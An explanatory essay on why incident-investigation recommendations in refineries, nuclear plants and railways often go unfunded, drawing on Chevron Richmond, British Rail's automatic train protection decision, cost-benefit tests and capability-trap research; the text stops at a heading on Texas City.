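# Turning incident findings into funded remediation in high-hazard organisations

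## How an incident finding becomes a paid-for repair

High-hazard organisations, such as nuclear operators, refineries, railways, airlines and space agencies, can kill many people or do very large damage when they fail. They routinely investigate their incidents. An investigation produces findings, which are conclusions about what was wrong, and usually recommendations, which are proposals to someone with authority to change something. If that person agrees, the recommendation becomes one or more corrective actions, which are specific pieces of work, each with an owner and a due date. Remediation is the completed and checked repair. An organisation can assign a corrective action and still run the equipment unrepaired for years.

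In August 2002 an employee at the Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, worked out that a pipe carrying hot gas oil out of the crude unit was probably corroding faster than before. An inspector then found that one 52-inch length had lost about a third of its wall thickness, and he recommended replacing it with a better steel at the next major shutdown, in 2007. The shutdown planners refused to replace it in 2007 and again in 2011, and on 6 August 2012 it burst. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) traces this history. The vapour cloud engulfed nineteen employees, all of whom got out. Six people had minor injuries, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017).

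Richmond is one of several such cases. The Energy Institute's *Learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2016) lists the space shuttle accidents, the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Macondo well among the disasters in which investigators cited a poor process for learning from earlier incidents.

### From the report to the recommendation

A hypothetical plant has a pressure vessel with a relief valve. If the pressure climbs too high, the valve opens and a pipe called the relief line carries the gas to a flare to be burned. On most days the line carries nothing, so a bad line doesn't reduce production. One March the valve opens for a few seconds, and an operator smells gas and finds a rust hole in the line.

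The operator decides whether to report an incident, and may not report a small leak that hurt nobody when the shift is nearly over. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, surveyed 303 Dutch safety professionals, and 19% named reporting as the main bottleneck in their organisation. A report can also be filed where nobody will look for it. At Richmond, nobody inspected the 52-inch length of pipe again after a discretionary measurement in 2002. Under company guidelines, inspectors were supposed to enter such measurements as notes in a "history brief", separate from the readings planners used to judge how long a pipe would last.

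Next, a supervisor or a small screening panel ranks the report by seriousness. If they rank it by what happened (a whiff of gas), the relief line gets a patch and nobody investigates further. The report gets an investigation if they instead consider what could have happened, such as the line bursting during a pressure surge with people underneath.

The manager who commissions the investigation sets its scope, and the easiest scope is the hole alone. These investigators measure the whole line. It is thin for forty metres because rainwater collects in a sag, and the inspection schedule had left it out. Investigators do not always look beyond the first thin spot. During the 2011 shutdown, Chevron found a 12-inch section of the same gas-oil pipe so thin that it had to be replaced at once, yet the managers did not take this as a warning about the 8-inch section, which was the same age and type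 of steel.

The investigators then recommend replacing the line in a corrosion-resistant alloy, re-routing it so that it drains, and adding it to the inspection schedule. The plant can price that work, but it could not price a recommendation to "consider improving the condition of relief piping". Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton write that staff typically distil recommendations into high-level "learning points" and circulate these through the organisation. The plant could do that within days and still not repair the holes in the relief line.

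### Accepted, assigned, dated and unfunded

A committee of department heads, or the plant manager, now accepts or rejects the recommendation. They can also choose risk acceptance, in which someone with authority decides to keep operating with a known fault. An open refusal leaves a clearer record than a noncommittal reply. *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations* (Cedergren, 2013) found that nearly every recommendation in Swedish railways came back marked "considered", including the 18% that led to no action.

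The committee accepts the action on the relief line and makes a maintenance engineer its owner. Items of this rank get six months, so the due date is 31 December. These details go into the plant's corrective action programme, the system that records problems, ranks them, assigns the work and tracks it to closure. The action joins the backlog, the accepted actions that are not yet complete.

At this point the paperwork is complete, but the repair has no funding. The due date came from the ranking, not from a budget, and the form has boxes for rank, owner, date and status but none for a source of funds. (The short definition of such a system in the US nuclear regulator's *Corrective Action Program* covers evaluating problems, setting priorities and tracking, and does not mention funding either.) The engineer can spend perhaps $20,000 on her own signature, and the new line will cost $600,000.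 The committee members who said yes agreed that the work should happen, but they did not decide what to give up for it, and it may well be that none of them could have.

In September 2009, Chevron's metallurgists, who worked in a separate technology company within the group, told refineries in a formal report to inspect every component of pipes like the one that later burst at Richmond. They sent the report to the reliability managers and metallurgists at each refinery, who seemed the right people to do the work and argue for it. Richmond's reliability department thought the work important, but saw it as "an ambitious, unfunded, and unsupported initiative" that its normal budget and headcount could not cover. No senior manager was responsible for it, and according to the CSB, the job of persuading the refinery fell to lower-level employees without decision-making or funding authority.

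The engineer needs either operating money or capital money, depending on the kind of repair she wants. Operating money pays for what the plant uses up within the year, such as wages, routine maintenance, inspections and patches. Accountants charge it against that year's profit, and the plant manager can usually move it around within limits. Capital money buys things that last for many years, and accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset. Getting it normally requires a written case, a cost estimate and approval from people above the plant, who compare the request with projects from elsewhere in the company. Accounting rules differ on what counts as capital, but replacing a short piece of pipe like for like often counts as maintenance, while installing forty metres of new alloy on a new route almost certainly counts as capital.

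A plant can patch a leaking relief line this month from its own operating budget, whereas replacing the line needs a decision from head office. The patch is a reasonable stopgap, but stopping the leak also weakens the case for replacement.

### Two calendars

Companies set budgets once a year, and by the time the year begins managers have promised nearly all of the money to named jobs. If an incident in June shows that a repair is needed, the repair has no budget line. The engineer can ask for a share of any contingency the plant holds, ask head office for extra money, or wait for the next budget. Otherwise somebody has to drop a job that was already promised money, and its owner will point out, often correctly, that it is also a safety repair.

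Large repairs also depend on the plant's shutdown schedule. Workers cannot remove the relief line while the vessel is under pressure, because that would leave the vessel unprotected, so the replacement has to wait for a shutdown. Refineries and chemical plants plan shutdowns years ahead and close the list of work early, because every added job can lengthen the shutdown, and the plant makes no sales until it restarts.

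The invented company's financial year starts in January. Managers submit budget requests by August, and the board approves the budget in November. The plant shuts down for major work every five years. The next shutdown is in April of the year after the incident, and planners closed its work list in February, a month before the valve lifted. The investigators report in June. A capital request needs a cost estimate based on a design, and the design isn't finished until October, so the request misses the August deadline. Managers submit it the following year, and the board approves it that November, half a year after the plant has restarted. The work then has to wait for the next five-yearly shutdown. Nobody refuses the repair at any stage, but it takes just over six years to get from the rust hole to the new pipe.

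The planners could have reopened the work list, or the plant manager could have ordered a special stop to repair the pipe. But a week's lost production might cost more than the pipe, so the repair is much more expensive outside a planned shutdown. In the meantime, the manager signs a risk acceptance, the engineer takes monthly thickness readings, and the due date is postponed.

The Richmond planners turned down requests using a set procedure. More than a year before each shutdown, they and the unit managers wrote a "Framing Document" that set out which kinds of work would qualify. A core team from six functions checked each request against it and passed only those that qualified to the refinery managers, who ranked them. The 2007 criteria allowed work needed to keep equipment running for ten years before its next inspection or maintenance. For 2011 the planners removed that criterion, and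 the core team was to refuse repairs unless the equipment would otherwise force a cut in output or a shutdown within five years. The readings on file indicated that the pipe would last until 2016, but they came mostly from fittings whose steel happened to corrode slowly. Under these rules the team turned down discretionary work that had no hard data to support it, even when the purpose of the work was to collect that data. Staff could have appealed to the unit's manager, but none did, and the CSB could not say whether an appeal would have succeeded.

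The stated reason for both refusals was a lack of evidence of thinning, not price, and Chevron did replace other parts of the same pipe in both shutdowns, so this is not clearly a case of a company refusing to pay. The case does show that the people who understood the hazard did not control the list, and that those who controlled it worked from partial readings.

### The work, the check and the closure

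Even a funded and scheduled job can shrink. When a shutdown overruns, its manager decides what to leave out. The Richmond unit manager approved continuous monitoring of the gas-oil pipe for 2007 using an experimental device, but the device covered only a small portion of the pipe, which did not include the 52-inch length. When its readings proved unreliable, nobody carried out the full manual inspection instead.

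After the work, an inspector should check that the new relief line is there and, separately, that it drains and has stopped corroding. Drupsteen and colleagues closely examined three Dutch companies and found that checks often covered only whether someone had taken the action. They found no example of anyone evaluating whether an action prevented further incidents.

Closure is the recorded end of a corrective action, usually decided by the action's owner or the programme's coordinator. An action can be closed without a repair. The engineer with the relief line, facing her third overdue notice, could close the item with the note "replacement request submitted". The note would be true, and the item would leave the backlog before the line was replaced. Outside bodies face a similar difficulty. After the fire, the CSB recommended that Chevron keep an auditable log of shutdown work that planners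 deny or defer, with a route for appeal. The CSB closed the recommendation as acceptably met in September 2017, after Chevron told it about the new database and confirmed the upgrades.

### How much is known about the later stages

Cedergren noted in 2013 that there was a large literature on methods of accident investigation but little on implementing the results. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson made the same complaint in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (2014). They took 55 incident investigations from a Swedish university hospital and asked the managers responsible, or their successors, what had become of 254 recommendations. The managers reported action on 45% and none on 33%; for the other 22% they did not know. The hospital had no proper system for recording what anyone had done. Many of the managers had changed, and the new heads of department had engaged with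 the old report in only 6 of 41 cases. The study covered only one hospital. It also counted work that had merely begun as action, so the 45% if anything overstates how many recommendations were implemented.

The Dutch survey is broader but weaker evidence, because it records what safety professionals think of their own organisations. Of the respondents, 98% said that their organisation had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 57% said so of intervention, the stage at which someone has to find the resources, and 53% of evaluation. Drupsteen and colleagues also multiplied together the shares of respondents who thought each stage went well (65%, 60%, 51% and 38%) and concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn. That figure may be too low, because multiplying assumes that doing well at one stage is unrelated to doing well at the next. If the same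 organisations tend to do well throughout, the share that manages all four could be as high as 38%. The three company studies provide more evidence about money. Planned actions got lost among many others, and the time and money available mostly determined the real priorities, which favoured short-term fixes over underlying causes.

Later research has not filled this gap, at least in health care, where much of it has been done. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of studies of hospital investigations, found relatively little research with data from real cases, and many of those studies did not report the recommendations' effects. Lea (2025), in *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, reports growing concern that investigations and their recommendations are not making patients safer. Neither the hospital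 study nor the Dutch survey recorded which recommendations had a budget, so there is very little data on the funding stage, where work on the relief line stalled.

People usually explain stalled repairs in one of four ways. The first is that the repair was not worth its cost and the money was better spent elsewhere. The second is production pressure, in which output, cost and schedule targets crowd out repairs that everyone agrees are needed. The third, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "normalisation of deviance", is that people live with a known fault for so long that they come to treat it as acceptable and no longer see a need to fund a repair. The fourth is that the recommendation was too vague or too weak, or arrived with too many others, for a sensible manager to pay for it.

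## The case that some findings should not be funded

Safety economists argue that an organisation that pays for every repair its investigators recommend may save fewer lives than one that turns some down, because its safety budget is limited. Suppose a railway has £10m left for safety this year and could spend all of it on either better brakes, which would prevent five deaths over their working life, or new fencing, which would prevent one. If the last accident happened at a broken fence, the managers will feel pressure to buy the fencing, and four more people will die than if they had bought the brakes. The fencing is also easier to defend in public because nobody will ever know whom the brakes would have saved.

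Economists propose giving each death prevented a consistent value and first funding the repairs that provide the most safety for the money. A recommendation can be ranked this way only if it includes a cost. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of consistent values for preventing deaths across government. According to the guidance, this would increase spending on some risks and curb it on others.

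Rankings of this kind can produce very lopsided results. ABCtales' *The Toss of a Coin*, a first-person account on a site for amateur writers, describes one such exercise on Britain's railways. The narrator recalls that some recommendations from the inquiry into the 1987 King's Cross underground fire came out at more than £100m per life saved, while a ban on smoking in enclosed stations halved the fire risk by itself. These figures come from one person's memory, and the account doesn't show how they were calculated. But the pattern is plausible, because once a cheap measure has removed most of a risk, later recommendations can reduce it only slightly, so they cost more per life saved.

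### Reasonably practicable

British courts have used a version of this argument since 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", a passage miners use to get about. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to comply, according to the summary in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). In Edwards, the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

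Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and did not have to act if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, the risk being insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes this passage in its guidance. The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" now limits the general duties of British employers.

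The test favours the repair because the owner must prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits. A repair that costs somewhat more than it is worth must still go ahead. HSE wrote this as a formula, which appears in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' copy of a draft. An owner divides the cost of the measure by its benefits and can decline it if the result is larger than a "disproportion factor". With a factor of 1, the test would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

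HSE inspectors judge the factor case by case. HSE's rules of thumb, which date from its submission to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE publishes the current *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* mainly for openness and does not expect the average company to read it.

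The formula also needs a price for a death averted, which economists call the value of preventing a fatality. It is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not a measure of what any particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2m to prevent one death on average.

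### A £2m repair

An accident at a hypothetical chemical plant would kill 20 people and destroy £500m of equipment. The plant's engineers estimate its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year. A £2m repair would cut that to 1 in 5,000 a year for the next 20 years.

The repair prevents an expected 0.0008 accidents a year, or 0.016 over 20 years. At 20 deaths per accident, that averts 0.32 deaths, worth £0.64m at £2m each. The repair therefore costs about three times its benefit. This calculation gives deaths averted in later years the same weight as deaths averted now, and discounting them would lower the £0.64m.

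With a factor of 2, the plant would have to spend up to £1.28m, so it may refuse the work, which costs £2m. With a factor of 10, the limit is £6.4m and the plant must do the work. If all 20 people are workers, a factor of 3 sets the limit at £1.92m, which is £80,000 less than the cost, so the plant may refuse.

The repair also averts 0.016 of a £500m loss to the plant, or £8m, which the calculation so far leaves out. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, subtracts the owner's savings from the cost before comparing it with the lives saved. Here the savings exceed the cost by £6m, so the owner should want the repair even if the accident would kill nobody, and a manager who refuses it on grounds of cost has miscalculated.

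If a second engineer thinks the accident is ten times less likely, the repair would cut the yearly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. It would then avert deaths valued at £64,000 and £0.8m of damage. After deducting the owner's saving, the net cost would be £1.2m, nearly 19 times the value of the lives, so the plant could refuse the repair even with a factor of 10.

Nobody can tell from the plant's own history which engineer is right. The plant had about a 98% chance of getting through the last 20 years without this accident if the first is right, and a 99.8% chance if the second is. In this example, their disagreement matters far more than the choice of factor, because their estimates are much further apart than the thresholds the two factors produce. Assuming the repair always removes four-fifths of the risk, the plant must make it with a factor of 1 if the yearly chance of an accident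 is above about 1 in 4,300, and with a factor of 10 if it is above 1 in 7,200.

### The backfit rule

American nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or changed requirement, or from a new interpretation by the regulator's staff, after a cut-off such as the issue of the operating licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* (section 50.109 of title 10) requires the NRC to find, before ordering a backfit, that the change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of the public or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

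The analysis can include the cost of shutting the reactor down, the radiation dose to employees, the burden on the NRC's staff and any risk a repair adds by making the plant more complicated. The NRC says the process is meant to provide discipline and predictability and to make the best use of its own resources and the operators'.

The NRC can require a backfit without applying the cost test in three cases: when the backfit brings a plant into compliance with its licence, the commission's rules and orders, or the operator's own written commitments; when it is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public; and when the NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate. The staff must still document why the exception applies. Cost can then influence only the choice between ways of meeting the requirement, and the operator ordinarily makes that choice.

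The NRC does not consider cost when a measure is needed for adequate protection, but it has to justify the spending on anything beyond that. The exception for written commitments matters for incident findings because, if an operator has promised the NRC a repair in writing, the NRC can insist on it without showing that it is worth the money.

The rule covers only backfits that the NRC seeks to impose. It does not require an analysis when the NRC decides against a backfit, or when an operator rejects a recommendation from its own engineers.

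The NRC is now rewriting much of its rulebook. According to its tracking page, an executive order of May 2025 gave it 18 months to issue final rules. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the July 2026 proposals include thresholds for design changes that the NRC itself initiates under two other parts of its regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes another proposal, which would remove the standard that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable".

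The commission has also proposed to end a rule on reactors' resistance to aircraft impact. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the commission did not quantify the rule's benefits when it made the rule, and has now concluded that the added safety for future reactors does not justify the cost. Cost tests can therefore remove old protections as well as block new ones, and a measure is harder to defend if nobody estimated its benefits at the start.

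### Automatic train protection

The best-documented refusal on cost comes from Britain's railways. Automatic train protection (ATP) is a computer-controlled system that stops a train from passing a red signal, going too fast or overrunning the buffers at the end of a line. The railways' chief inspecting officer wrote in his report for 1985 that some form of ATP would have to come, but conceded that one could argue the investment was unjustified because serious accidents were rare. British Rail took this latter view until November 1988, when its executive agreed to introduce a version of ATP over ten years for £140m.

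The next month, on 12 December, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the crash to a loose wire, left behind during rewiring, that kept a signal from turning red. ATP relies on the signalling, so it probably would not have prevented this crash. Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, still called ATP vital to the future of safety on the railway and recommended it.

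Hidden also examined how British Rail had tried to value ATP. Staff had estimated what accidents it would have saved between 1970 and 1986, using the Department of Transport's figure of £500,000 for a road death, and arrived at £6m to £10m a year. They thought the numbers too rough to take further. Hidden objected that a road death was a poor guide to the cost of a fatal rail accident, and that British Rail had compared savings with installation costs over ten years instead of the system's whole working life. Before discounting, ten years of savings come to £60m to £100m, well short of the £140m installation cost, but 20 years bring £120m to £200m, which is about break-even or better.

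Hidden asked the government and British Rail to review their methods so that they could put a financial value on safety. But the transport secretary, Cecil Parkinson, promised MPs that finance would be no obstacle to carrying out the inquiry's recommendations, according to Teletext's *BR Faces Safety Row* (1995).

British Rail tested ATP on two routes, the Chiltern and Great Western lines, and repeated the calculation. In 1994 it put the net cost of fitting the whole network at about £759m over 20 years, a figure a minister later gave Parliament (Hansard, 1996). According to the trade magazine StrategicRISK, British Rail's best guess was that ATP would save about 50 lives, at roughly £14m each. The accepted value of preventing a death was then about £700,000 on the roads and perhaps £2m on the railways.

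Brian Mawhinney, by then the transport secretary, rejected network-wide automatic train protection (ATP) on 30 March 1995. His statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995) made nearly all of the economists' argument. The accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had advised that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money.

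The minister offered cheaper devices in place of ATP. One would remind a driver stopped at a red signal not to start again, and could deliver up to a quarter of ATP's benefit. Another would improve the existing warning system so that it braked a train approaching a red signal too fast. ATP would stay on the two pilot routes and become standard on new high-speed lines.

If each life saved is valued at £2m, ATP cost about seven times its benefit. That cost would be grossly disproportionate under the factor of 2 that HSE's nuclear inspectors took as their starting point for low risks to the public, but not under their factor of 10 for high risks. The refusal to fund ATP therefore depended partly on treating train travel as fairly safe, which it was. *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (1996), a journal article reviewing the decision, accepts both that ATP would certainly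 save lives and that its costs far outweighed its benefits.

Some parts of the network offered better value than the average. Michael Meacher, speaking for the opposition, told the Commons in July 1995 that fitting the busiest 30% of the network would cover 80% of passenger miles, as Hansard records. If costs were proportional to track length and benefits to passenger miles, fitting those lines would have cost a little over £5m per life saved. That assumption is generous, since busy lines also have more trains to equip. Meacher also claimed that this could have saved dozens of lives in the previous five years, which is hard to reconcile with British Rail's estimate of 50 for the entire scheme. But he was right to question a choice between fitting the whole network and fitting none of it, and the commission had itself asked for a study of where partial fitting might be worth the cost.

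Ministers repeated the refusal in March 1997 (Hansard, 1997). That September an express passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. In October 1999 another train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station, and 31 people died. The Independent then pointed out that key recommendations from the Clapham inquiry, including ATP, were still outstanding after 11 years.

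The two crashes do not show that the sum was wrong. Deaths in rare accidents come in clusters, so a bad few years can follow a sound estimate. Even if ATP would have saved 100 lives instead of 50, the cost would have been about £7m for each, still well above £2m. In February 2000 a minister said only that British Rail's figures would need recalculating for any specific proposal, according to Hansard (2000), because the answer depended on the system, the timing and the level of risk. (The US Congress later settled a similar question by ordering railroads to install positive train control.)

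The crashes do count against what happened after the refusal. Southall is on the Great Western line, where the pilot equipment was already in place, but Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* reports that only the crash provided the incentive to bring it into full operation. The £14m figure does not justify that delay, because it included the price of equipping the whole network. The improved warning system became the Train Protection and Warning System, but Britain's railways did not fit it widely until the early 2000s, after both crashes. A joint inquiry into train protection reviewed 20 years of such decisions and, in Brightmine's account, found little evidence of long-term planning.

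### Where the test is weakest

The argument for refusing a repair assumes that somebody will spend the money on a better one. British Rail had no reliable way to do this. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a competition regulator, found in 1987 that the railway did not rigorously rank its investment projects, because managers said that capital was not short. By 1989 they were ranking projects within each business sector but, as Hidden heard, found it much harder to rank them across sectors. If a manager turns down a poor safety project and the money goes into new carriages, the refusal has saved no lives. Economists can answer that this is a fault in the budgeting, and that paying for every recommendation would not fix it. That is fair, but a refusal is easier to defend when the manager can name the better repair and show that it is funded.

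Critics also object that nobody knows the probabilities well enough for these calculations, and the disagreement between the two engineers shows how much can depend on them. Refusing to estimate does not help, because whoever decides about the £2m repair still has to assume that the probability is above or below roughly 1 in 5,000. Riddington, who used ATP on a route west of London as his test case, proposes replacing the single expected value with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which an analyst runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and shows decision-makers the full range of results.

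The plant can use the same arithmetic to decide when to pay for better information. If the two engineers are equally likely to be right, the plant should do the repair, even though there is a 50% chance that this will waste about £1.1m. An inspection that settled the question first would be worth up to about £570,000. When a probability is poorly known, there is therefore often reason to pay for measurements before refusing funding.

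Another objection is that the people who pay for a repair may not be the people who suffer without it. In the invented example, the owner stands to lose £500m and so has a strong reason to act. If the equipment were worth £5m and the 20 people lived across the road, the owner's expected saving would fall from £8m to £80,000, and nearly all the benefit would go to the neighbours. The legal test partly answers this objection because it counts a death the same whoever owns the plant, but it doesn't address the same split inside an organisation.

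At British Rail, every investment proposal needed a business sector to sponsor it, and sector managers had little reason to adopt a safety scheme that earned nothing. Maurice Holmes, the director of operations, warned about this in January 1988. He thought the tougher scrutiny of spending was right, but did not want "a major disaster with loss of life" to be what forced British Rail to invest. After he became director of safety that November, he could get such refusals overturned. In the small example Hidden records, a sector director rejected the railway inspectors' recommendation to put hammers in certain carriages and was overruled.

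The ATP refusal was unusual because it was public. British Rail's report went into the House of Commons Library in July 1994, the commission's advice followed, and a named minister gave his reasons. Anyone who disputed the figure of £14m a life could say which part of it was wrong, and ministers could re-examine the figures after Ladbroke Grove. Most refusals leave a much smaller record. A British employer has to prove gross disproportion if a case comes to court, but a repair that slips from one budget to the next may never reach court.

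Defenders of the cost test should want refusals in writing more than anyone, because without a record they cannot tell a considered decision from neglect. An economist unsure about the pipe at the Richmond refinery would first have paid for the measurements that the planners' rules excluded.

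## The case that production pressure crowds out repair

The cost test assumes that somebody compares a repair with other uses of the money. Many repairs stall before anyone makes that comparison, because the people who would do the work are busy meeting this month's target. Everyone agrees on the repair, but it waits until those people have time. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why that time may never come. Repenning and Sterman drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including oil, chemicals, cars and semiconductors.

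### How a cut comes to look like a gain

In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on "capability", the usable output each hour yields. Capability depends partly on the condition of the machines and the skill of the staff. Maintenance, training and improvement build it up, while wear and staff turnover steadily reduce it. Managers cannot set its level directly and can only change how fast they add to it.

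Senior managers set an output target that is usually higher than what the process delivers, and they can close the gap in two ways. In the "work harder" loop, they press people to work longer or harder, and output rises. In the "work smarter" loop, they press people to improve the process, which raises capability and then output. An hour spent on improvement can make every later hour more productive, whereas overtime raises output only while it lasts. But improvements take months to pay off in a simple process and can take years in a complex one such as product development, and some fail. A manager with a broken production line and a waiting customer will understandably choose overtime.

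The two loops compete for the same hours. Once staff have given up their breaks and evenings, any extra production time has to be taken from maintenance, which Repenning and Sterman call the "shortcuts" loop. It works immediately, because a machine that misses its service this week usually still runs this week, and supervisors get a "grace period" of higher output and lower maintenance bills. Later the machines break down more often and output falls short again. Managers then press for more production hours, which are also taken from maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this spiral the capability trap.

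The spiral can also run upwards, since reliable machines free time for more upkeep. Landry and Sterman explain in *The Capability Trap* that this is less common because extra production work automatically takes time from upkeep, while the time that better machines save goes back into upkeep only if managers choose not to use it to cut costs.

### Forty hours a week

A hypothetical team works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them on upkeep, which is just enough to hold its capability steady. The manager needs more output and cancels the upkeep. The team now has 40 productive hours instead of 32, so output rises by 25%, from 100 to 125. Capability then erodes by 5% a month. Output falls to 119 by the end of the first month, then to 113, 107 and 102, and drops below its original level in the fifth month. After about nine months, the team's total output is no higher than if it had kept up the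 upkeep.

A manager who reads quarterly results will be slow to notice the problem. Average output is 16% above the old level in the first quarter and within 1% of it in the second, which looks like a return to normal. The results don't look like trouble until the third quarter, more than six months after the decision, when output is 15% below the old level.

Suppose the manager restores the 8 hours of weekly upkeep after six months, when output has slipped to 92. The team immediately loses a fifth of its productive hours while its equipment is still worn, so output drops to 74. Recovery is slow because 8 hours a week was only enough to offset normal wear. If each hour of upkeep restores as much capability as it used to, output takes 23 months to get back to 92.

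The manager's decision therefore looks bad for almost two years if people compare output with the month before the decision. They should compare it with what output would have been without upkeep. Output would have kept falling in that case, and actual output is higher after a little over three months, but nobody at the plant can observe what it would have been otherwise.

The team could restore its capability faster, in under five months, by spending 16 hours a week on upkeep, but output would first drop to 55. Contractors could do the extra work without that drop, if a team already behind its target could get the money to hire them.

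The problem is worse with safety equipment. The hypothetical manager can at least see from the output figures that something is wrong, but the owner of a corroding relief line gets no such warning. Landry and Sterman point out that these defects can accumulate unnoticed until they cause an accident.

### Blaming the workers

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers in the trap tend to learn the wrong lesson from it. In their example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person and thinks the staff are slacking. Under pressure, the staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees the extra output but not where the hours came from, and so overestimates the staff's slack by a factor of three. When capability falls months later, the manager concludes that they are slacking again.

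Staff make this mistake more likely by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress review the "liars' club", because each overstated progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would come out first. When managers discover this, they monitor their staff more closely, which takes up still more time. Companies also tend to promote people who rescue late projects, and find it hard to reward people for preventing a crisis.

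A manager who wrongly blames a problem on indiscipline has more reason to pay for a training campaign than for a new pipe, so the mistake can affect which incident findings get funded.

### The field cases

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on 64 interviews to compare two improvement programmes led by the same executive in one division of a US carmaker. The factory programme cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one, and freed enough floor space for the division to drop two of its five planned new plants. The product development programme was supposed to raise throughput by 50% in two years, but it missed most of its objectives. Managers said the engineers lacked discipline, while the engineers said they had no time to learn the new tools on top of their normal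 work. Repenning and Sterman chose these programmes for their contrasting results, so the study illustrates the trap but cannot show how common it is.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. A team under Winston Ledet, a manager there, modelled the problem and turned the model into a game in which a mechanic could play the plant manager and see how tempting it was to cancel maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not randomly assigned, so the better-run ones may have joined first.

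BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team also stopped the refinery wasting butane in its flare, which team members had known how to do for eight years. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5m a year.

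It is hard to see how cost could have justified refusing the butane repair, which paid for itself in little more than a day. Repenning and Sterman think the staff had come to believe that they had no time for improvements and could not make a difference. The Lima figures come largely from papers given at refiners' conferences, not from an independent audit, and may well show the programme at its best, but a much smaller saving would still have justified spending $5,000.

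### Drift, and why disaster is rare

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on human error and industrial safety, described how similar pressures lead to accidents. He pictured everyday work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by looking for savings, and staff push it away from overload by looking for easier methods. Both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

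People adjust how they work every day, so this drift can happen without anyone deciding to take a risk. Safety campaigns counter it only while somebody keeps them going, but the pressure to save money and effort is constant. In a plant with several layers of protection, losing one layer usually has no visible effect, so staff cannot tell how close they are to the boundary. Rasmussen thought that accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from this kind of drift, not from a coincidence of unrelated errors. He wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and train people to cope near it. His diagram has no quantities, so nobody can use it to predict how fast a particular plant will drift.

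*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) offers an explanation for why cost-cutting is common but disasters are rare. It cites a survey in which 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and accounting studies suggesting that firms which do this often perform well. In the paper's model, managers who miss a revenue target move effort from building capability to earning revenue. Capability always recovers if they do this mildly, but if they do it aggressively, there is a threshold below which it does not recover. A firm below the threshold cannot meet its target with the capability it has left, so its managers keep moving effort away from capability until the firm fails. In one pair of simulations, a firm recovers from a 25% revenue shock but collapses after a 30% shock under the same management.

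Managers cannot easily find this threshold by experience. If a cut stays above the threshold, it works, which encourages a deeper cut in the next downturn. Rahmandad and colleagues also found that, among the simulated firms that survived, those that pursued revenue hardest had the steadiest results, so other managers would want to copy them.

The results come from simulated firms and concern revenue, so they apply to explosions only by analogy. The threshold also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can wait to see whether a firm survives cutting upkeep and then say which side of the threshold it was on. Testing the theory would require measuring capability before the outcome was known.

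### Texas City

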